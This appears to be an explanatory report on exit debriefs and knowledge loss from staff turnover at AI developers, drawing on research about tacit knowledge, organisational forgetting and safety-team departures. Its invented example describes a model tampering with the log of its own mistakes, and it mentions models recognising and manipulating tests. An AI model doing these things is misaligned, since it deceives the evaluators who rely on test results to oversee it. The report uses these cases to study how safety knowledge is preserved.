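# Debriefing departing staff to preserve safety knowledge at AI developers

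## What is an exit debrief, and what is it meant to save?

An exit debrief is a structured spoken interview in which an organisation tries to record what a departing employee knows about the work. The nuclear power industry has an established form of it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) gives plant managers guidelines and sample questions. Exit debriefs could also be used by AI developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who leave these companies know things they never wrote down, some of which bear on whether a model is safe to release. How much of this a debrief could save depends on the kind of knowledge, because people can state some of what they know as soon as they are asked but may be unable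 to state the rest at all.

In an invented example, an evaluator, someone who designs and runs tests of how a model behaves, resigns from an AI developer after eighteen months. One of her tests gives the model a long piece of office work and, partway through, a chance to alter the log that records its own mistakes. The latest model altered the log in 2 runs out of 400, or 0.5 per cent, and her team reported the figure to their managers as good news. She does not believe it, because in 340 of those runs the session crashed before the model reached the log, and the scoring script counts a crash as honest behaviour. In the 60 runs where the model did reach the log, it altered it twice, a rate of more than 3 per cent. She mentioned the problem to a colleague who has since left, but nobody else knows about it. She had meant to repair the script before the next model arrived. She also has other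 grounds for doubt, which she would find harder to explain.

Her doubt matters because somebody will rely on the score when deciding whether to train, release, restrict or withdraw a model, or whether to accept evidence about its dangers. Senior executives generally make these safety decisions on advice from safety staff, and they work largely from summaries. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the central summary is a Risk Report, in which the company explains whether it thinks a model's benefits justify the risks of training or deploying it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, recounts that earlier versions of the policy also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, has had the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. People in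 these positions are unlikely to read 400 transcripts themselves.

### Other ways of passing on what a leaver knows

Several other procedures surround a resignation or a finished piece of work, and organisations often confuse them with a debrief.

| | Who asks | Who listens or reads | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit interview | The personnel department | The personnel department, sometimes senior managers | Notes on why the person is leaving |
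| Written handover | Nobody; the leaver chooses what to include | The successor | A document about current duties |
| Exit debrief | An interviewer, often with the manager and the successor | The people in the room, and later staff | Notes or recordings, and guides that draw on them |
| After-action review | A facilitator, ideally with no part in the event | The people who took part | A short report with recommendations |
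| Whistleblower's disclosure | Nobody, to begin with | A regulator, a court, a board or a journalist | Whatever the recipient keeps, usually beyond the employer's control |

Most employees are familiar with exit interviews. *Exit interviews*, a guide for policy research institutes from On Think Tanks, describes one as an open discussion between the departing employee and a human resources representative. The evaluator's interview would cover her pay, her manager and the job offer she left for. If she brought up the crashes, the human resources representative could not tell whether they mattered.

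The term "exit interview" does not reliably distinguish an exit debrief from a personnel conversation. In the IAEA's table of methods, it means an exit debrief, a series of meetings in which the departing employee, a leader and the person taking over the work take notes on job knowledge. Miami University's *KM / Knowledge Exit Interview Process* describes a similar procedure and states that it complements the personnel conversation without replacing it. One research laboratory combines the two. Its template, the *Lab Exit / Transition Interview*, allows 30 to 60 minutes for a session that covers what knowledge lives only "in your head" as well as recommendation letters and the alumni page. A small group may not have time for two meetings, but a departing member who is about to discuss her reference has some reason to be tactful about what went wrong.

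A written handover has a narrower purpose. *Knowledge Management and Organizational Learning* (2020), a United Nations policy for peace and political missions, describes handover notes as "not strictly speaking a learning tool" and says they exist so that the successor can carry on with the duties. The UN also requires senior staff to write an end-of-assignment report, a personal account of challenges and lessons, and invites departing mission leaders to an informal debriefing at headquarters. The evaluator's handover note would probably say where the code is, which tests are due and whom to call when the computing cluster fails. Writing alone, she might not realise that her successor didn't know about the crashes, and so might leave them out.

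In a debrief, someone other than the departing employee helps choose the topics. Under Miami University's procedure, a facilitator first asks the manager where losing knowledge would do the most harm, then holds several short sessions with the employee. The questions include what would break if she left tomorrow, which criteria she uses when no policy exists, and how she recognizes that something is wrong. The facilitator turns the answers into guides or decision trees, the employee checks them, and the successor, if there is one, confirms that they are usable. The IAEA expects many such cases to involve an interviewer trained in elicitation, meaning any technique for drawing out knowledge that an expert does not volunteer. *Best Practice Lessons Learnt* (Adami, Hassan and colleagues, 2013) describes an example from peacekeeping, an exit interview and oral history project at the United Nations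 Mission in Sudan.

An after-action review follows an event, whether or not anyone is leaving. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) describes it as a professional discussion of a training exercise. A facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, then leads a discussion in which the soldiers work out for themselves what did happen. The United Nations advises its missions to begin a review within two weeks, while memories are fresh and the team is still together, and to finish the report within four weeks of starting. A note-taker drafts the report and the participants check it. People of any rank can take part, and the review is not an appraisal of anyone's performance. Reviewing a workshop may take less than an hour, while reviewing an operation may take a full day. If the evaluator's team had held such a review after the test, someone might have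 mentioned the crashes to colleagues who could check the script.

A whistleblower, unlike the employee in all of these cases, decides for herself to speak, and goes outside the ordinary chain of command because she believes that her employer has done wrong or is hiding a danger. A faulty scoring script is not by itself wrongdoing, so the evaluator has no such disclosure to make. But if she had reported the fault and the company had relied on the score to release the model anyway, the same fact that would have helped her successor in a debrief would be evidence against her employer. An interviewer cannot always know in advance whether a departing employee will describe an ordinary fault or evidence of wrongdoing.

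### Knowing without being able to tell

A debrief is meant to save tacit knowledge, which is what a person knows and uses but has not written down, and perhaps cannot fully state. The idea comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins from the same observation. For example, a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory of how she does it.

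In his explanation, Polanyi distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. A person attends to a whole, such as a friend's face, by relying on many particulars, such as the set of the eyes and the line of the chin. She knows these particulars only through what they contribute to the whole. If she turns her attention to them one by one, they stop working as clues, much as a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times. In his account, recognising an illness works the same way. A student can learn the list of symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless until he has learned to apply it with patients.

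Polanyi allowed that analysis can recover some of the particulars of tacit knowledge, as motion studies do for bodily skills, but asking the person can produce a wrong answer. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, yet they named the wrong syllables when questioned. They were using a cue, a sign in the evidence that a person notices and acts on, but they described it incorrectly.

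Later writers widened the term. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), defined tacit knowledge as things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He studied measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings once set vibrating, which physicists express as a quality factor, or Q. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, while laboratories elsewhere could not get past roughly 50 million. Much depended on how one hung the crystal from its thread. A team in Glasgow passed 100 million only in June 1999, after an exchange of visits and a further week's work beside a Moscow physicist.

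That definition covers both knowledge that nobody has set out and knowledge that nobody can set out. Neither kind is in the files, and a debrief can obtain only the first by asking.

### What the evaluator could say

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The evaluator has some of each, in unequal amounts.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge a person could describe if she took the trouble. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or two people may have what he calls mismatched saliences, where the one who knows does not realise that the other needs telling, and the other does not know what to ask. The evaluator's knowledge of the 340 crashes is of this kind. The question "when would you not believe this score?" would bring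 it out in a few minutes, unless the evaluator was embarrassed at having left the fault in place. Collins found that much of the tacit knowledge in his early study of laser builders was relational, although it looks and feels like the deeper kinds until someone states it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the trained body, like balance on a bicycle. Office work involves little of it. The evaluator's closest equivalent is her skill at reading transcripts. After reading thousands of them, she can sense within a few lines that the model is behaving as it does when it has recognised a test. Anthropic concedes in its policy that models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It is debatable whether the evaluator's skill counts as somatic. Polanyi would have called it recognising a physiognomy, or characteristic appearance, which he thought was an intellectual skill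 structured like a bodily one.

Collins holds that somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit, meaning that research could one day describe the skill. The person who has the skill may still be no better able to describe it than the cyclist is, so an interviewer should not expect too much. In a conversation, the evaluator could point to transcripts that made her uneasy and name some of the cues, but she might name the wrong ones, as the subjects of the syllable experiment did.

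Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living in that group, as they acquire the unwritten rules of a language. Taber (2013), reviewing the book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, stresses that Collins locates this knowledge in society and treats the individual as a kind of parasite on it. In Collins's example of the master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on a community's standards. The evaluator's team has similar standards, such as how hard one must try to provoke bad behaviour before a low number counts as reassuring, or what a certain colleague means by "looks fine". She learned them in meetings, by hearing people object. She could recite past verdicts to an interviewer, but a newcomer would still have to learn to give such verdicts by working in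 the team. The team keeps this knowledge when she leaves, so long as enough of her colleagues stay.

A fourth case is knowledge that nobody knows they hold. Collins called this unrecognised knowledge in the sapphire paper. An experimenter does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Suppose the evaluator always builds her test from old, untidy project folders because they are to hand. She doesn't know that the clutter makes the test look like real work, so the model behaves more naturally in it. When her successor tidies the folders, the rate of tampering falls and the model appears to have improved.

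Asking her directly would not bring this out, because she would sincerely answer that she had nothing to add. An interviewer who had her go through the procedure step by step, as Miami University's questions require, might record the untidy folders without anyone realizing they were important. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI-development activities, chiefly to catch security threats and misconduct. Such logs could also show which folders she used, but someone would still have to suspect that the folders mattered.

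Collins insists that these kinds of knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so an interviewer will not encounter them one at a time. If asked why she distrusts the score, the evaluator may say only that it looks too clean. That remark could rest on the crashes, on her skill at reading transcripts, on her team's idea of a fair test, or on all three. The crashes are the easiest to put into words, so she will probably mention them first, and she may well believe that she has then explained herself.

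## What do organisations lose when people leave?

Organisational forgetting is the loss over time of skill that an organisation once had. Economists have measured it mainly in factories and shipyards, because there they can count the hours of labour that go into each unit. Those hours normally fall with practice. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* traces this observation to T. P. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that aircraft took less labour as a manufacturer built more of them. Engineers came to expect the labour per aircraft to fall by 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled.

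On Wright's rule, an aircraft from ten years ago counts for as much experience as one from last month, so costs can only fall. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple proposed a version in which experience wears off. They applied it to the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Each month,

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

where K is the stock of experience, q is output, and λ (lambda) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing wears off, and K is simply the number of ships built so far.

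Suppose a shipyard finishes ten ships a month and keeps a fraction λ of its accumulated experience from one month to the next. Its stock of experience grows until it loses ten ships' worth each month, at which point the stock is 10/(1−λ). That is 250 ships' worth if λ is 0.96, but only 40 if λ is 0.75. If the yard then shuts for a year, the stock shrinks to λ¹² of its former size. With λ at 0.96, the yard keeps 61 per cent, or 153 ships' worth. With λ at 0.75, it keeps 3 per cent, or little more than one ship's worth, and has to relearn almost everything.

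Published estimates vary about that widely. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay, Argote and her colleagues concluded that the shipyards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge a month, a monthly retention rate (λ) of 0.75 to 0.85. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives, accounted for changes in what the yards were building, and found much less forgetting. The essay gives his estimate as 3 to 6 per cent a month, and Thompson himself acknowledged that the true rate might be zero.

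Darr, Argote and Epple also found forgetting in pizza stores. For *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, they collected weekly data from 36 stores in Pennsylvania over a year and a half. Unit costs fell as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind the savings was quickly lost.

Benkard's data cover the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied between 4 and 42 a year. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Hours then rose again, peaking at plane 181 in March 1980. Wright's rule cannot reproduce that rise, because it predicts that hours fall as more planes are built. Benkard's equation lets experience fade over time and allows for a new model that shared only about 70 per cent of its production tasks with the old ones. It fits both the fall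 and the rise, with λ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, at 0.96. On these estimates, a doubling of experience cut labour by 35 to 40 per cent, so halting production for a full year would add roughly 35 to 45 per cent to the hours needed for the next plane.

Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports a challenge to this reading of the L-1011 from the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. In their model, parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft explained most of the rise in costs on McDonnell Douglas's MD-80. Their case is weaker for the L-1011, where they had to use a stand-in for parts shortages because Lockheed's figures were not available. They also looked at strikes, when workers are away but supervisors keep the line going, and found that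 costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. That is decent evidence that a plant can survive a pause, but it has less bearing on permanent departures, because strikers come back with what they know.

### Separating departures from rustiness

All of this forgetting could have happened without anyone resigning, since people who stay also get rusty. Benkard could not tell how much of Lockheed's loss came from departures and how much from workers who had not done a particular job for months. López and Suñé point out in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that the older studies had the same problem. When Argote and her colleagues added hiring and firing to their shipyard model, these did not contribute significantly to changes in productivity. Darr and his colleagues suspected that high turnover caused the forgetting in the pizza stores, but could not establish it.

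Companies can also lose knowledge when staff change jobs internally. Aircraft makers' contract with the machinists' union let senior workers claim a better post when one fell vacant. Another worker then took the post they left, and so on down the ranks. Benkard reports that a single opening could affect as many as ten positions. An employer that debriefs only people who resign would miss most of those moves.

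To separate the effect of people leaving from that of skills fading through lack of practice, a researcher has to know who did each piece of work and when each person joined and left. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) reconstructed such histories for paramedics in Mississippi, using records of about 613,000 ambulance runs for injuries between 1991 and 2005. For runs from 2001 onwards, they studied the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

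Researchers estimated that, over three months, an ambulance company kept 77 per cent of the experience of paramedics who had stayed and 37 per cent of the experience of those who had left. Compounded over a year, that leaves about 35 per cent for the stayers and less than 2 per cent for the leavers. On these figures, turnover accounted for about 62 per cent of the forgetting and rustiness for the other 38 per cent. Perhaps the companies kept some of the leavers' experience because skills had passed to colleagues, but if so, those skills did not last.

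Turnover rates alone would not have shown this. Two companies that each lose one paramedic have the same rate, even if one has lost a veteran and the other a beginner. The rates can also overstate the effect of turnover. David and Brachet found that companies across the state with high rates of hiring and leaving had much slower runs, but the link almost disappeared when they compared each district with itself over time. One possible reason is that small companies have higher turnover rates and tend to work in the countryside, where the drive to hospital is long whoever is driving.

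The effect on patients' waiting time was modest. A paramedic with 50 per cent more experience completed a run about 40 seconds faster. A company can therefore lose most of a leaver's experience, as defined in the model, and still perform nearly as well as before. The loss matters more where performance improves more steeply with practice, and it improved far more steeply at Lockheed.

López and Suñé add a complication from a plant that cuts salted codfish, where they recorded who worked at the saws over 225 shifts and how long each person had done the job. About three permanent cutters ran the line at first. In the busy season the firm raised this to between six and ten, partly with temporary workers, who approached the fast-moving blade cautiously. Productivity fell, although the line's total experience of cutting fish was still growing. The new arrivals had lowered the average knowledge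 per worker, which can happen without any experienced worker leaving.

### What the deaths of scientists reveal

Factory and ambulance work differs from research. Studies of it also leave cause and effect unclear, because people often resign for reasons that would have hurt performance anyway, such as a failing project. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths, which are no more likely on failing projects.

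"Superstar Extinction" drew on a pool of 10,349 eminent life scientists and identified 112 who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research, excluding anyone whose death colleagues might have foreseen. It compared their co-authors, 5,267 pairs in all, with similar researchers whose eminent co-author had lived. The bereaved co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. A UC San Diego summary of an early draft reported that the decline began only several years after the death, so a manager who checked on a team six months after a departure might find nothing wrong.

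Azoulay and colleagues found the steepest falls among co-authors who worked on the topics closest to the dead scientist's, and they conclude that these people had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. Co-authors of scientists with good connections at the main American funding agency did not suffer more than others, which counts against the idea that the dead scientists had mattered mainly as patrons. Recent collaborators should have suffered clearly more if the trouble had been a gap in joint projects, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

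This result casts doubt on the idea that better records can make up for a departure. The scientists in the sample had published an average of 139 papers, all of which their co-authors could read. After a scientist died, the co-authors probably missed his or her continuing suggestions and objections more than a record of what he or she had known. No interview can collect those suggestions and objections in advance. The sample is an extreme case, though, because these were exceptional scientists who had no chance to hand anything over. Someone who resigns can prepare a successor and may still answer questions a year later.

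### When turnover does little harm

The damage from turnover depends a good deal on how much of the work the organisation has set out in procedures, because a new employee can follow a procedure without having met the person who used to do the job. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, Ton and Huckman used 48 months of turnover data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but the link was weaker in stores whose managers tried to keep operations close to prescribed standards.

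Some turnover may help. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) examines 30 divisions of a single public agency and finds that where rules prescribe the task closely, performance rises with turnover up to a point and then falls. The University of Arkansas' *The Match Game* describes research by the management scholars John Delery and Nina Gupta that links the effect of turnover to how a company makes its money. A firm that has invested little in its people loses little when they leave, but high voluntary turnover "can be devastating" for a firm that depends on its investment in them.

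A departure might help a team if the leaver was bad at the job or defended a method that everyone else had outgrown. A newcomer may also know something the team does not, and will ask about practices that the team stopped noticing long ago. For example, a successor reading the evaluator's scoring script for the first time might ask why it counts crashes as honest behaviour. Colleagues who have quoted the resulting figure for a year are less likely to ask. Something similar may happen across science. The summary of the superstar study suggests that when one circle of researchers shrinks after a death, another may slowly grow to take its place. That would help the field, but not the laboratory that lost its source of ideas.

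Strict procedures preserve mistakes as well as good practice. If the evaluator's team runs her test exactly as she left it, the team will keep the false figure of 0.5 per cent but lose her reason for not believing it. A measure of how smoothly the team carried on after she left would not show this loss.

### Productivity is a poor guide to safety

The studies of turnover described so far measured costs, profits, service, speed or publications, and none counted accidents or injuries. David and Brachet's study comes closest, since reaching hospital sooner improves an injured person's chance of survival. Their work supports a plausible route from turnover to harm, but they could not link any run to a death because Mississippi did not systematically collect data on what happened to patients afterwards.

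Safety can fall while productivity rises. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examines Calship, one of the largest wartime yards, where output per worker rose substantially. Much of the gain coincided with heavier investment in equipment and a fall in quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew. Anyone who counted only the hours per ship would have attributed the whole gain to learning.

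The rates of forgetting may not apply to judgement either. David and Brachet cite research on individuals in which speed faded faster than accuracy, and skills that follow a fixed sequence of steps faded most. Shipbuilding and ambulance work involve many such steps, and performance in them is usually measured by speed. A safety specialist who stays in post may therefore keep her judgement for longer than a λ of 0.75 or even 0.96 would imply, but this doesn't help the organisation once she has left.

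Software development is closer to the work of an AI developer, but the evidence there is thinner. In *Please Don't Go*, Carvalho, Cruz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 software engineers and 8 chief executives, then surveyed 326 engineers in 25 countries, and identified 19 reasons why engineers leave. They treat lost knowledge as a known consequence of turnover, along with delays and higher spending, but did not set out to measure it. *Organizational Memory Loss*, a newsletter essay, mentions a 2025 study of computing projects at 94 American federal agencies in which turnover significantly disrupted results. That disruption could have come from lost knowledge, or just from jobs being vacant while the agencies looked for replacements.

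### Which departures cost most

The ambulance study showed that turnover rates are a poor way to identify damaging departures. It makes more sense to look at the work the person did, and above all at whether anyone wrote it down. David and Brachet argue that without records, remaining staff have nothing to refresh their memories with and new staff have nothing to learn from. The retail study is consistent with this, although shop procedures cover simpler matters than safety tests do.

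It also matters whether anyone else knows the work. Kleiner and his colleagues attributed the quick recoveries after strikes to supervisors, who understood production and had kept the line running. If only one person understands a task, nobody can keep it going after that person leaves. A large team has the same problem if each member does work the others have never tried.

Knowledge of rare tasks is also at risk. Benkard thought that forgetting at Lockheed was fast partly because workers repeated some jobs so rarely. When a task comes up twice a year rather than every week, a successor has few chances to find out what the leaver forgot to mention. By the time the successor notices the gap, the people who could have filled it may have left too.

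The evaluator has not written down her doubt about her score or told anyone about it, and it concerns a test that runs only when there is a new model to examine. A manager going by her eighteen months of service would probably have put her low on the list of people to debrief.

Some of what she knows would soon have lost its value anyway. David and Brachet note that an organisation loses less from a departure when technology is changing, because the change makes old experience obsolete even if the person stays. Her sense of how the current model writes when it has recognised a test may be of little use with the next one, but her knowledge of the fault in the scoring script will matter for every model the team tests until somebody repairs it.

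## How fast do staff leave AI developers, and how new are those who stay?

AI developers lose staff at rates not unusual for technology companies. But the fastest-growing ones hire so quickly that most of their researchers and engineers have probably been there for less than a year. Few people at such a company can remember why it made a decision two years ago, even if hardly anyone has resigned since.

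Most of the evidence comes from outside firms that follow people's careers through public information. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's August 2026 findings. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, provides older figures on how many new employees stay, based on LinkedIn profiles.

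| | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | New employees still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |

The hiring ratios cover different periods, which makes DeepMind hard to compare with the other two. Its ratio is for a single quarter in which it lost its chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other well-known researchers. The ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic are for 2025, before a run of departures from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Zeki also left out managers and executives, and may have undercounted everyone else because it relied on public information.

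A company's ratio of hires to departures can fall even if departures don't rise. One that loses 100 people a year and cuts its annual hiring from 1,200 to 200 sees its ratio fall from 12 to 2. DeepMind's ratio fell by about that much between the second quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, and slower hiring may partly explain why.

SignalFire's figures come closer to an exit rate, the share of staff who leave in a year. If a developer keeps 80 per cent of new employees for two years, and loses the same share of those remaining each year, then about 11 per cent leave a year. The same calculation gives 12 per cent for DeepMind, 18 per cent for OpenAI and 20 per cent for Meta, where 64 per cent of new employees stayed for two years. SignalFire (2026) puts yearly attrition among engineers at a dozen large technology companies at about 9 per cent, but that figure includes long-serving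 staff, who may be less likely to leave than new ones.

The retention figures are old. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic employees in the sample joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was new. Press accounts disagree about what SignalFire measured. SignalFire says it looked at people hired at least two years earlier and counted those still there at the end of their second year. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, instead describes the 80 per cent as retention among people hired over the last two years, which would imply an exit rate about twice as high.

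Another SignalFire report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are growing their engineering teams two to three times as fast as they lose people. On any reading, that is far below Zeki's ratio of 22 for Anthropic. The two firms may be counting different jobs over different dates, but the gap is so wide that all these ratios are useful only for rough comparison.

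Even a moderate exit rate can break up a team within a few years. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left the company. That is about 11 per cent a year over five years, close to SignalFire's rate for DeepMind as a whole. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, adds that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original authors in the year to July 2026 to other work, ranging from its Gemini models to nuclear fusion.

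### How growth shortens tenure

If nobody leaves a company, half its staff will have joined since it was half its present size, so the median tenure (the length of service that half the staff exceed) is the time the company took to double. If headcount grows by a steady share g each year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / r, where r = ln(1 + g) is the equivalent continuous rate. OpenAI's growth of 97 per cent gives an r of 0.68 and a median tenure of about one year. Anthropic's growth of 152 per cent gives 0.92 and nine months.

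Departures shorten tenure further. Let h be the exit rate, also written as a continuous rate, so that a fraction e^(−ha) of any group is still there after a years. The company's whole staff a years ago was e^(−ra) times the size of its staff today. The people who now have more than a years of service are the members of that earlier staff who stayed, so

share of staff with more than a years of service = e^(−(r+h)a)

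This share is one half when a = ln 2 / (r + h), so that is the median tenure. SignalFire's two-year retention of 80 per cent for Anthropic gives h = −ln(0.80)/2, or 0.11. The same calculation gives 0.12 for DeepMind and 0.20 for OpenAI.

| | Median tenure if nobody left | Median tenure with departures | Share of staff with more than two years' service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.9 years | 1.9 years | 48% |
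| OpenAI | 12 months | 9 months | 17% |
| Anthropic | 9 months | 8 months | 13% |

Departures shorten median tenure at Anthropic by only about a month, so errors in the exit rate should not change the estimate much. SignalFire's figures imply that 11 per cent of Anthropic's research and engineering staff leave each year. Zeki's ratio of 22 hires per departure, combined with growth of 152 per cent, implies only about 4 per cent. Using the lower rate lengthens median tenure by less than three weeks.

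Errors in the growth rate matter more. Zeki's rates appear to be averages since 2022, and a company's growth may have slowed over that period. If OpenAI grew at a steady 50 per cent a year, for example, its median tenure without departures would be a little over 20 months instead of 12.

The calculation fits DeepMind worst because it assumes that a company has always grown at its present rate. On that assumption, fewer than 3 per cent of DeepMind's staff would have been there for over ten years. But DeepMind was already a large research organisation before the recent boom, and the people who left in 2026 included David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and had been there for nearly 13 years. DeepMind's growth has probably slowed too. If 12 per cent of staff leave each year and two people arrive for each one who leaves, headcount is growing by about 13 per cent a year,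 half of Zeki's average. A median of 1.9 years is therefore probably too low for DeepMind.

Stock market listings could change the exit rates. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* in October 2026, a step towards selling its shares to the public. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers choose employers partly to obtain shares before a listing. These researchers will have one less reason to stay once they can sell their shares.

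### Few people remember earlier decisions

Safety decisions often depend on earlier ones. Someone reviewing a test may need to know why the team chose a particular threshold, or why it abandoned a different test that seemed better in theory. If nobody had left Anthropic during two years of growth at 152 per cent a year, only 16 per cent of its research and engineering staff would have been there at the start of the period. Departures lower this to 13 per cent. At OpenAI, departures lower the share from 26 to 17 per cent.

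Most of the people who were present still work at the company, and its growth has not made them forget more. But each of them now has about seven newer colleagues at Anthropic and about five at OpenAI, and a newcomer with a question may not know whom to ask. López and Suñé found a similar dilution among the codfish cutters they studied.

Suppose a safety team of eight has the same mix of newer and longer-serving staff as Anthropic as a whole. On average, one member was there two years ago. If that person resigns, the team has lost one employee in eight, which is ordinary for a technology company over a year, but no one who remains saw how the team used to make its decisions.

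In a company that grows this fast, someone who joined fairly recently can have served longer than most colleagues. The evaluator in the invented example resigned after 18 months. On these figures, she would have been at OpenAI longer than 73 per cent of her colleagues, or at Anthropic longer than 79 per cent. Reserving debriefs for people with five or ten years' service might make sense at a power station, but at these companies it would exclude almost everyone.

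Many new arrivals have done similar work elsewhere, so short tenure does not necessarily mean inexperience. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He had been there for four months after working at OpenAI from 2023, according to 不懂经 (2026) in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Someone like him can bring years of skill to a new employer but has no memory of what that employer decided before he arrived.

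### Departures from safety teams

No AI developer appears to publish an exit rate for its safety staff. The closest figure is a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. By late August, he said, about 16 remained.

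By Kokotajlo's count, the safety group lost 14 of its 30 people, or 47 per cent, in well under a year, while SignalFire's figures imply a loss of 18 per cent a year for OpenAI as a whole. His count shows that a safety group can shrink much faster than the company around it. However, Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, his numbers were approximate, and he left out other people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. He was also describing an unusually bad year, so his count would be a poor guide to an average one.

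For the period since then, the public record consists of named departures and of changes to teams, nearly all of them at OpenAI:

- In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Goldman reports that some of its members moved to teams where they could continue similar work.
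- In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, announced that he was leaving and that the company would distribute his AGI Readiness team among other teams.
- By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment, a team it created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees moved to other teams. In the same month, as Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly.
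- In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left as the company merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president, Mia Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such reorganisation in less than two years. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, had resigned days earlier, according to Gizmodo. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left that month.
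- At the end of July 2026, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that both accounts agree on the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.
- In August 2026 news emerged that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left after less than a year in the job. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her exit with those of Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal.
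- In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and called for safeguards like those of nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported.

Readers cannot calculate an exit rate from this list because it does not give the total number of staff who could have left. It also over-represents prominent people and public resignations. An evaluator who quietly takes another job will not appear in it, although she may know more about a particular test than the head of her department. OpenAI may predominate because safety staff leave it more often, because journalists watch it more closely, or because it had more safety teams to reorganise.

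The list does show how often responsibility for safety has changed hands at one company. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and took over safety systems from Lilian Weng in 2024. When he left, Saachi Jain became interim head, the third person in charge of that function in about two years. Each would have had to learn which of the team's results to trust. Heidecke's work had included the company's evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

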